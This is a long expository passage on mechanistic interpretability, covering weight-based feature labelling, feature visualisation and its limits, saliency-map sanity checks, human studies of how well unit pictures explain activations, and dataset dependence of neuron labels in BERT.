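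In MAPS, the labels come either from the researcher who chooses the word pairs or from a language model. Elhelo and Geva showed GPT-4o the most prominent entries for 2,224 heads in two models, and it described a pattern for 62% of them. The rate was much lower in early layers, perhaps because what those layers compute does not correspond to words. In a human check, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern. MAPS leaves out the query-key table, so it describes what a head does with a token but not when the head attends to that token.

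### Transcoders and a formula for features

Transcoders are wider, sparser substitutes for MLP layers that let researchers read the weights between features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Dunefsky and colleagues penalise the total activation during training so that most features stay at zero.

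Suppose that feature i has activation zᵢ on some token. It adds zᵢ times its decoder vector dᵢ to the residual stream. A feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j is therefore

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ).

Here the dot product is the virtual weight, the part that stays fixed across inputs. If dᵢ = (2, 1) and eⱼ = (3, −1), the virtual weight is 5, and the contribution is 2 when zᵢ = 0.4 and nothing when zᵢ = 0. When the influence passes through an attention head from another position, the expression becomes

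attention × zᵢ × (eⱼ · W_O W_V dᵢ),

where only the last factor is fixed. The method doesn't explain the attention itself. Dunefsky and colleagues take it as given on each input.

One can label the earliest features by taking the dot product of each feature's encoder vector with every token embedding and looking at the tokens that score highest. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, these were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests Eastern European surnames.

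To test how much such information reveals, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify features without reading any text that activated them, though they could still measure activations on the hidden text. For one feature in layer 8, early features whose top tokens were semicolons contributed strongly. Features for an opening bracket, surnames and years contributed from earlier positions. The researchers guessed that the layer 8 feature responds to semicolons between academic citations. When they then read the texts, one of the strongest examples was "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

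This is good evidence that fixed connections can lead to a correct label, although it comes from a few case studies. The label for the layer 8 feature depended on labels for features in layers 0 and 6. The layer 6 feature's label, "surname", came from two layer 0 features, whose own labels came from lists of tokens.

### WeightLens and CircuitLens

*Circuit Insights* automates this kind of reasoning with a method called WeightLens. For each feature, it first finds tokens whose embeddings have unusually large dot products with the feature's encoder vector. It then finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one and adds their tokens to the candidates. Finally, it runs the network on each candidate token alone and keeps only those that activate the feature. The result is a short list of tokens, which can also include tokens that the feature makes more likely in the output.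 WeightLens needs no collection of texts and no language model to write the labels, but it does need to run the network to test the candidates.

That step matters because large weights can be misleading. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to forms of the word "all". The tokens with the largest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A better clue is its strong connection from a layer 18 feature whose top tokens are forms of "all". But checking tokens one at a time can remove useful clues. Another feature, which responds to Python code that draws graphs, has a strong connection from a feature for "plots" and "plotted". These words don't activate it on their own, so WeightLens drops them and keeps "receptor", which does.

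WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. *Circuit Insights* compares its descriptions for Gemma with two sets that language models wrote from texts that activate the features, one from the website Neuronpedia and one from a method called MaxAct*. Averaged over the ten layers tested, the scores were:

| | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
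|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Clarity is high if a language model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature strongly. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on ordinary texts that match the description than on other texts, and purity is high if the feature is active only on matching texts. Faithfulness here, unlike the faithfulness of a circuit, measures whether changing the feature's activation changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output. WeightLens does best on clarity, which makes sense because its descriptions are lists of words that each activate the feature. Its lower purity suggests that many features also respond to context, which a list of single words can't capture. All three methods score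 very low on faithfulness, so none of their descriptions captures much of what a feature does to the output.

A companion method, CircuitLens, handles features that depend on context. It collects texts that activate a feature and traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention. It then hides the other words, groups the texts by the features and heads involved, and has a language model describe each group. For example, one feature in layer 12 seemed to respond to unrelated things. The traced tokens, such as "this", "former" and "latter", showed that it responds to references to a specific thing, often one the text has already mentioned.

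CircuitLens therefore uses both the dataset and the language model again. Its average clarity was 0.43 with 24 million tokens of text, and adding the words from WeightLens raised this to 0.51. It reached 0.62 with 2.3 billion tokens and no words from WeightLens, but that version also used only the strongest activations, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

### Splitting a single neuron

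Transcoders only approximate the layers they replace, so it would be useful to read the original neurons directly. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) do this with a method called ROTATE. They had noticed that when a neuron's weights represent a single concept, a few tokens in the vocabulary tend to get extreme scores while most score near the average, a pattern that can be measured with kurtosis. ROTATE searches for directions that are close to the neuron's weight vector and have high kurtosis. After finding each one, it sets aside the top tokens and searches again. These directions are called vocabulary channels.

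Channels can be found without data, but labelling them requires texts that activate them. To label each channel, Avrahamy and colleagues gave a language model these texts and the channel's top 50 tokens. They then had a language model write new texts, some that matched the label and some that didn't. Depending on the model and layer, the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts for 46% to 71% of the labelled channels. When a channel fails this test, the channel itself may be wrong, or only its label.

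### How much of the meaning comes from the labels

In the small output-value table, the entry for "France" and "Paris" was 3. If the tokens had only numbers, say 17 and 502, the same entry would mean that attending to token 17 raises the logit of token 502 by 3. This describes the entry completely, but nobody would recognise it as knowledge of geography. The geographical part of the interpretation comes from the words "France" and "Paris" and from a person who knows how they are related.

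Some readings depend less on labels. The claim that a head copies is about a token's effect on itself, so the token's meaning doesn't matter. The sign of a weight and its place in a grid also come from the network alone. But most readings, such as "this head maps countries to capitals" or "surnames contribute to the citation feature", depend on labels for both the input and the output.

These labels are not equally reliable. In a model with one attention layer, the row for "France" describes what happens when the head attends to that token. A label for a feature in layer 12 is a guess based on pictures, sample texts or the labels of earlier features. *Circuit Insights* warns that errors in early descriptions would build up from layer to layer without the check on single tokens.

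## Do pictures made from a unit show how it treats ordinary images?

In an image network, the labels for the two units that a weight connects often come from feature visualisations. Such a label is useful only if the unit's response to the generated image helps predict its response to photographs.

### From noise to a picture

Training changes a network's weights to suit a set of images. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the goal as

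x* = arg max f(x),

where f(x) is the unit's activation on an image x, and x* is the image that makes it as large as possible. The search usually starts from random noise. The gradient of the activation gives the rate at which it would rise as each pixel became brighter, so one moves all the pixels a small step in that direction:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this many times gives a picture with a high activation. It may not be the highest possible, because the search stops at any image that no small change improves.

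Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* that generated images can separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, a wheel detector is probably active on many photographs of roads, but a generated image can activate it without showing a road.

Following the gradient alone produces an image full of fine noise, which activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate this noise to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They did not fully understand what causes the noise, but part of the cause seems to be layers that read the image at regular intervals, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

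### What the penalties contribute

To get a recognisable picture, researchers add a penalty. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the new goal as maximising

s(x) − λR(x),

where s(x) is the activation, R(x) is large for images that are unnatural by some measure, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A common choice for R is the total difference between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses fine noise but also softens real edges.

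Suppose a unit reads an image of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and its activation is the first pixel minus the second. Without a penalty, the image that maximises the activation is (1, 0), the sharpest possible edge. Now suppose we subtract a penalty λR from the activation, where R is the squared difference between the pixels. If d is the first pixel minus the second and λ is 1, we maximise d − d². The best difference is then 0.5, as in the image (0.75, 0.25), and doubling λ reduces it to 0.25. The unit still makes the first pixel brighter than the second, but the edge is softer because of the penalty.

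Another method is to shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The strongest constraint is a second model, trained on real images, that limits the search to images like them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say this gives the most realistic pictures but can make it unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the second model. A picture's realism is therefore weak evidence that it describes the unit well.

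Zhou and colleagues also point out that the search looks for the single best-scoring image, which can be very unusual when images have many pixels. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. Similarly, a visualisation can combine everything that activates a unit, at an intensity that no photograph has.

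One picture can also suggest too narrow a label. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit whose visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They generated several more pictures at once, rewarding differences between them. Some had no eyes, and the pictures mostly shared the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur, broadly supported relabelling the unit as a detector of fur texture.

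### Comparing pictures and photographs layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes visualisations the same way as photographs. They used InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve detectors, and made pictures for the units in its last layer. Each of these units stands for one class, such as cats, so its label is certain. If the picture made for the cat unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

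For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the activations on pairs of inputs. The correlation is 1 when two inputs rank the units in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They compared the result with two reference levels. The upper level is the average similarity between photographs of the same class, and the lower level is the average similarity between photographs of different classes. The rescaled score is

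(S_picture − S_different) / (S_same − S_different),

where S_picture is the similarity between a class's visualisation and its photographs. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, a cat and an aeroplane 0.3, and a cat photograph and the cat visualisation 0.32. The score would be 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1, barely above the level for unrelated photographs.

The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the real network's layers and rose only in the last third. In those first two thirds, photographs of cats produced activations about as similar to those from cat visualisations as to those from photographs of flowers or pizza. Other measures of similarity gave the same results.

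Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its simplest features, such as colours and edges, but argue that it should still resemble them in the layers that respond to object parts and more complex concepts. The rise towards the end is also less reassuring because the search had directly raised the activation of a last-layer unit, and similar activations in late layers can come from different paths through the network.

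The researchers conclude that these visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence against the pictures they tested is strong, although the score is a rough measure because it counts every unit in a layer, including those with little effect on the class. Photographs of aeroplanes, for example, often share a blue sky as well as wings, which raises the upper reference level. A picture showing only wings could then score below 1 even if the class unit used nothing else. But this would explain a score of 0.7 more easily than a score near 0. The published comparison covers one network and one way of making the pictures, so other methods need to be tested separately.

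### What the highest activation can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on any method that shows only the inputs that activate a unit most and least, so better pictures would not solve every problem.

They treat the unit as a function f that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible image. They assume a perfect visualisation, which gives the exact images that activate the unit most and least, and the activation for each. A user then predicts f(x) for other images by some rule. One simple rule is to guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, which is never wrong by more than half the range.

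According to the theorem, no rule has a better guarantee. Take any rule and any function f in one of the classes that the theorem covers, such as neural networks. The same class contains a function f′ with exactly the same visualisation as f, for which

largest error ≥ (f′max − f′min) / 2.

Two functions of a single pixel show why:

f₁(x) = 10 × ReLU(x − 0.9)

f₂(x) = 10 × ReLU(x) − 10 × ReLU(x − 0.1).

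The functions f₁ and f₂ both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. But f₁ stays at 0 until x reaches 0.9, while f₂ reaches 1 by x = 0.1, so f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1 at x = 0.5. A user who has only the visualisation cannot tell them apart, so any prediction for x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Knowing that both functions are small ReLU networks that never decrease would not help.

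Geirhos and colleagues considered stronger and stronger assumptions about f. They also tried an easier question, which is whether f(x) is closer to the highest or the lowest activation:

| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x), even roughly? | Can the user tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to reduce its error on data | No | No |
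| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The weighted sum with two inputs is particularly relevant to reading weights because the visualisation shows the sign of each weight but not its size. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. With a single input, the two extremes determine the whole function because it is a straight line. For a black box, the activations at the extremes don't determine the activation anywhere else.

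These results concern the worst case. The largest error may occur on an arrangement of pixels that no camera would produce, and f′ may be a function that training is very unlikely to reach. The theorem therefore shows that predictions from pictures can't be guaranteed to be accurate, but not that they are usually poor, which would have to be tested with human viewers. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations change while its behaviour on ordinary images stays practically the same.

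### An earlier dispute about saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels of one image that mattered for a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether such maps depend on the trained weights at all. They replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network.

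Some other maps changed in ways that were hard to see. One method multiplies the gradient by the image. On a white digit against a black background, the background pixels are 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape appears even with an untrained network. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, although the rank correlation between the map's signed values before and after had dropped to about zero.

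Later researchers kept the principle but questioned some of the conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that if an image contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to that object. Their maps would then be similar even if the saliency method worked. They built a task from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it marked only the relevant photograph in the trained network and both photographs in the untrained one.

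Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise score very well on these checks, because two unrelated noise maps have little in common. They also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's activity in place, so a correct map should stay partly the same. When they instead blurred parts of the image and compared the effect on the prediction with the map, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient.

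Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the randomisation test to reduce these problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. No method was consistently best across their datasets and networks, and they concluded that all performed poorly in absolute terms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting such explanations, treats the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient.

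*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes feature visualisations from a network with random weights as a control, to check that the patterns in the other visualisations come from training. This comparison can show that a picture depends on what the network learned, but not that photographs activate the unit in the same way.

### Pictures closer to photographs

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and wanted to combine it with other tools. Their claim that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them is harder to defend. A generated image does cause its unit to activate, but the layer-by-layer results suggest that photographs often activate the unit in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the pictures useful for forming hypotheses, though not for confirming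 them, and recommend always using them with other evidence, such as photographs from the dataset.

Newer methods are designed to keep generated images closer to natural ones. MACO, from 2023, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at a level typical of photographs and changes only how the frequencies line up. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), MACO's pictures for 500 classes were closer to photographs in the network's intermediate layers than pictures made with the 2017 method.

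Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stopped maximising the activation altogether. They take a set of reference photographs, record how the activations are distributed in several layers, and adjust the generated image until its activations have a similar distribution. For units inside the network, they also weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the chosen unit, so that a picture for a beak detector does not fill up with grass. They tested class pictures from several methods on the network that produced them, ResNet50, and on CLIP, a separate model:

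| Images | ResNet50 picks the right class | CLIP picks the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Photographs that the network classifies correctly | | 69% |

The low scores in the first column are surprising, since the 2017 method directly raised the score of the right class. Görgün and colleagues found that such pictures seem to contain irrelevant features that lead the network to predict other classes. In a map of ResNet50's activations just before the output, the 2017-style pictures for five dog breeds clustered together, away from the photographs of every breed. VITAL's pictures fell among the photographs of the right breed.

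That success partly follows from the method, because VITAL optimises for activations like those on photographs. This also makes the pictures depend on which reference photographs are chosen. If a unit responds to something absent from those photographs, the picture is unlikely to show it, even though finding such things was one reason to generate images.

Zhou and colleagues generate a sample of images instead of a single best one. If p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, they aim to draw each image with a probability proportional to

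p(x) × exp(βs(x)).

Images that activate the chosen feature become more common, and β controls by how much. Suppose 90% of natural images have an activation of 0 and 10% have an activation of 1. If exp(β) is 9, the two groups have weights of 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 9, so each makes up half of the sample. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to natural images, as measured by KL divergence. In practice, an image generator replaces p(x).

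They tried this on 100 features from a transcoder for DINOv3, an image model, and compared the resulting pictures with MACO's at similar activations. Their pictures scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO's, and human raters also found their pictures clearer. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that influence the model.

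*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives an example of such patterns. A search adds sparse marks to a white canvas until the result scores as very similar to a chosen target under an image encoder, a network that turns images into vectors. When the nearly blank image is blended with a real image of the target, the similarity often falls sharply and recovers only as the real image comes to dominate. The similarity should have stayed high if the nearly blank image were a faint version of the real one. The encoder can therefore produce much the same output in two separate ways, and a method restricted to natural-looking images would miss one of them.

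## What do people learn about a network from pictures of its units?

Someone who looks at pictures of a unit may gain a feeling of understanding, an ability to predict how the unit responds to new images, or knowledge of how the network produces those responses. Each needs different evidence. Ratings are enough to measure the feeling. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students looked at pictures of features and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each one was interpretable. Prediction has to be tested on images the viewer has not seen. The test also needs a comparison group that doesn't see the pictures, because some answers are easy to guess. A viewer who knew how the network produces the responses could say which earlier units excite this one, or what would happen if someone ablated a particular weight.

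### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people can predict activations inside InceptionV1. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The reference images were either feature visualisations made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet.

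In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any reference images, they scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. So the visualisations helped, but photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, helped more. People were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72% of the time with visualisations and 91% with photographs. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than those who did not.

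One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural images. That aim is reasonable for labels that people will apply to photographs, but it means the experiment can't show whether visualisations reveal patterns that photographs lack.

Participants' sense of understanding did not closely match their scores. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the visualisations were, and their average rating was neutral. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and did not know how they had done it.

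### Larger models and harder tests

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether units become easier to interpret as models grow. They collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine models. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about one million to 400 million images.

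With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better with larger models or models trained on more data, and did slightly worse with the newest designs than with InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine. Photographs again helped more than visualisations.

The 80% score was for test photographs from the two extremes of each unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the experiment with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with visualisations it was close to chance. This may be because these photographs activate the unit for a different reason than the reference images do. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tailed off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, which makes a sudden change in behaviour less likely but doesn't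 rule out a polysemantic unit whose different meanings produce overlapping activations. In either case, the viewers had learned about the unit's strongest responses and much less about the rest, which fits the proof by Geirhos and colleagues that a unit's responses at the extremes do not determine its responses in between.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another reason to discount the scores. Suppose the least activating reference images all show corn, and so does one of the two test photographs. A viewer can correctly pick the other photograph as the more activating one without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6%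 of the time for ViT-B/32.

The condition without references in the 2020 experiment could not reveal this shortcut because it also removed the least activating images. The shortcut also affects comparisons between models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when each score is measured from the model's own baseline. Elimination can't explain all the correct answers, though, because people in the 2020 study who saw one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones were still right 73% of the time.

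### Covering part of a photograph

Choosing between two whole photographs can't show which feature a unit responds to when the features usually occur together. Most photographs of cars show both wheels and windows, so a viewer who thinks a unit responds to wheels will usually choose correctly even if it responds to windows. Covering the wheels would show which of the two the unit responds to.

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, built a task on this idea. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch over part of the image. In one copy, the patch was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. Each type of reference image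 had its own group of 50 crowd workers, and two of the researchers also did the task:

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67–68% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(For visualisations, the paper gives 68% in its abstract and 67% in its results.)

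All the pictures helped a little, and none helped significantly more than another. People did fairly well without pictures, probably because units often respond to the main object. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scores 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area. With pictures, people scored only about four or five percentage points higher than these simple rules.

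These results count against the 2017 claim that generated images isolate what causes a unit to activate. If that claim were true, the generated images should have had a clear advantage over photographs on this task. But the patch had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always cover exactly the relevant part of the image. People also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. Other pictures may also work better. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a similar experiment with 174 participants and units from the output layer, where the type of visualisation and the choice of network both significantly affected people's success.

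### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without answer options, so that participants could not guess by elimination. They studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Participants saw a feature visualisation made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

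The analysis covers 377 participants and six models. Two of these had learned to classify labelled images, while the other four, known as foundation models, had more general training. A pointing score of 50 is chance, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were:

| Model | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (classifier) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
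| ViT-S (smaller classifier) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at pointing to them and agreed least about what they were. The differences in confidence are small, and six models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result shows that confidence can be a poor guide when comparing models. All four foundation models scored below the classifier of the same size, which supports the earlier finding that progress in computer vision has not made units easier to interpret.

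The pointing task has its own weakness, because the "right" place comes from a heatmap, which only estimates where the feature is active. Scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method still gave broadly the same ranking of models.

Clearer pictures can improve people's descriptions. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate pictures against a word or a set of photographs, and to describe other pictures without a hint. Pictures made with VITAL did better than those from older methods. The researchers acknowledge that supplying the word can bias the ratings, so the unprompted descriptions are better evidence. But these descriptions mainly test whether people can tell what a picture shows. If a unit's picture clearly shows a beak but the unit responds to something else in most photographs, "beak" will be a bad label for the unit.

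### Labels from language models

Language models now write many of the labels that people read. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to base each label mainly on text where the feature is strongly active, and to write short fragments with "no hedging". So readers see a confident phrase whether the evidence was strong or weak.

Researchers often ask people to check such labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted a language model's features into categories such as "semantic" and "syntactic". Two graduate students reviewed a sample and disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of the features. This suggests the categories are fairly clear to people, but their review didn't test whether a label predicts when a feature will be active.

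*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes what may be the most common check of a unit's label, in which raters see only the inputs that activate the unit most and judge whether the label fits them. A label that is far too broad can easily pass. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 10 photographs of corgis and 0 on 990 other photographs, 90 of which show other dogs. The label "dog" gets a perfect score because it fits all ten of the top photographs. But it also fits the 90 photographs of other dogs, which don't activate the unit, and its correlation with the unit's activation over all 1,000 photographs is only 0.30.

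*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of correlation to compare five labelling methods on 200 units from two image models. Crowd workers marked which photographs contained what the label named, and the researchers estimated how well those marks matched the unit's activations across the whole dataset. Two methods that use large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, averaged about 0.12. The best method reached 0.19, perhaps because it fits its labels to the full range of activations instead of only the highest.

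Some of the shortfall comes from the crowd workers, who made mistakes on about 13% of images in a trial run, and some comes from polysemantic units, which a single phrase can't describe well. Even so, correlations this low mean that someone who relied on a typical label would predict the unit's activations poorly. The experiment tests the labels, since the crowd workers didn't have to work out what the unit does.

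### Reading too much into a plot

Professional model builders can also overestimate what they have learned from a picture. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists who used two popular tools for explaining models of tabular data. The tools chart how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a prediction.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts income from census data. They had planted problems in the data. For instance, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only four participants noticed something was wrong. One saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts 5.6 out of 7.

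In a later survey of 197 data scientists, between 1.9% and 5.6%, depending on the chart, could accurately describe the axis that showed the scores, and around half did not understand it at all. Some participants saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real charts, but were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and considered the model about equally ready for use.

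However, people who felt they understood the charts tended to answer more multiple-choice questions about them correctly, with a correlation of 0.49. These charts describe whole models of tabular data, so the figures can't be applied directly to pictures of units, but they do show that technical experience is not enough to prevent the problem.

### Intuition and falsifiable claims

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that relying on intuition has led interpretability researchers to misleading conclusions and "illusory progress". They consider pictures especially risky because a striking image can make people feel strongly that they understand the network, whether or not the image represents it accurately. People who look through pictures by eye can also easily pick the ones that support what they already believe.

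Their objection also applies to what people infer from a correctly labelled unit. A unit may respond to cats without being important for how the network recognises them. In an earlier study, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty that discouraged units from responding to some classes more than others. The networks largely worked without such selective units, and some performed better. Finding a selective unit in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network needs it.

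They ask for claims that an experiment could prove wrong. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. A better version predicts that ablating units selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, with larger reductions for more selective units. It also includes the rival prediction that, if the network represents curves mainly through combinations of units, removing the right combination should do more damage than removing single units.

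Looking at pictures can still be a good way to find hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos agree, calling intuition "an indispensable first step". The viewing experiments also support this, since people choose between extreme photographs much better with pictures than without. But the hypotheses then need to be tested, as researchers did when they rebuilt the curve detectors by hand.

### Predicting a response without knowing the weights

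One of Leavitt and Morcos's complaints is that researchers rarely test whether their methods help people. Experiments with viewers do test this, but viewers can succeed at all of the tasks in these experiments without knowing anything about the weights.

Suppose that a wheel detector's activation w is always between 0 and 1. In one network, a later unit takes input from it through a weight of +1, so the later unit's activation is

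ReLU(w) = w.

In another network, the wheel detector inhibits an intermediate unit, which in turn inhibits the later unit. Both connections have a weight of −1 and both units have a bias of 1, so the later unit's activation is

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − w)) = 1 − (1 − w) = w.

The later units in the two networks have the same activation on every image, so the same photographs activate them most, and covering part of an image affects them equally. A person could choose the right photograph every time, predict the effect of covering any part of an image, and accurately describe both units as wheel detectors without being able to tell whether the connection into either unit is positive or negative.

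Ablating that connection does distinguish the two networks. In the first, the later unit's activation falls to 0 on every image, but in the second it rises to 1, even on images without wheels.

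## Does a unit keep its meaning on another dataset?

Researchers usually label a unit based on the inputs that activate it most in one dataset. If that dataset consists of questions from one website, the label may be accurate only for such questions. The best-known demonstration of this problem uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the 768-entry vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, treating each entry as a neuron. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model. The questions that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton, so the neuron seemed to stand for song titles.

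They then tried passages from Wikipedia. The top sentences there began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a sample of sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. All three patterns came from the same neuron, with the same weights.

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four corpora containing 624,712 sentences: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a larger random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. They picked 25 neurons at random and showed annotators the ten sentences from a corpus that most activated each neuron. For comparison, they also showed the top ten sentences for 33 random directions, which are randomly weighted combinations of all 768 neurons, and 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators judged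 each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were random.

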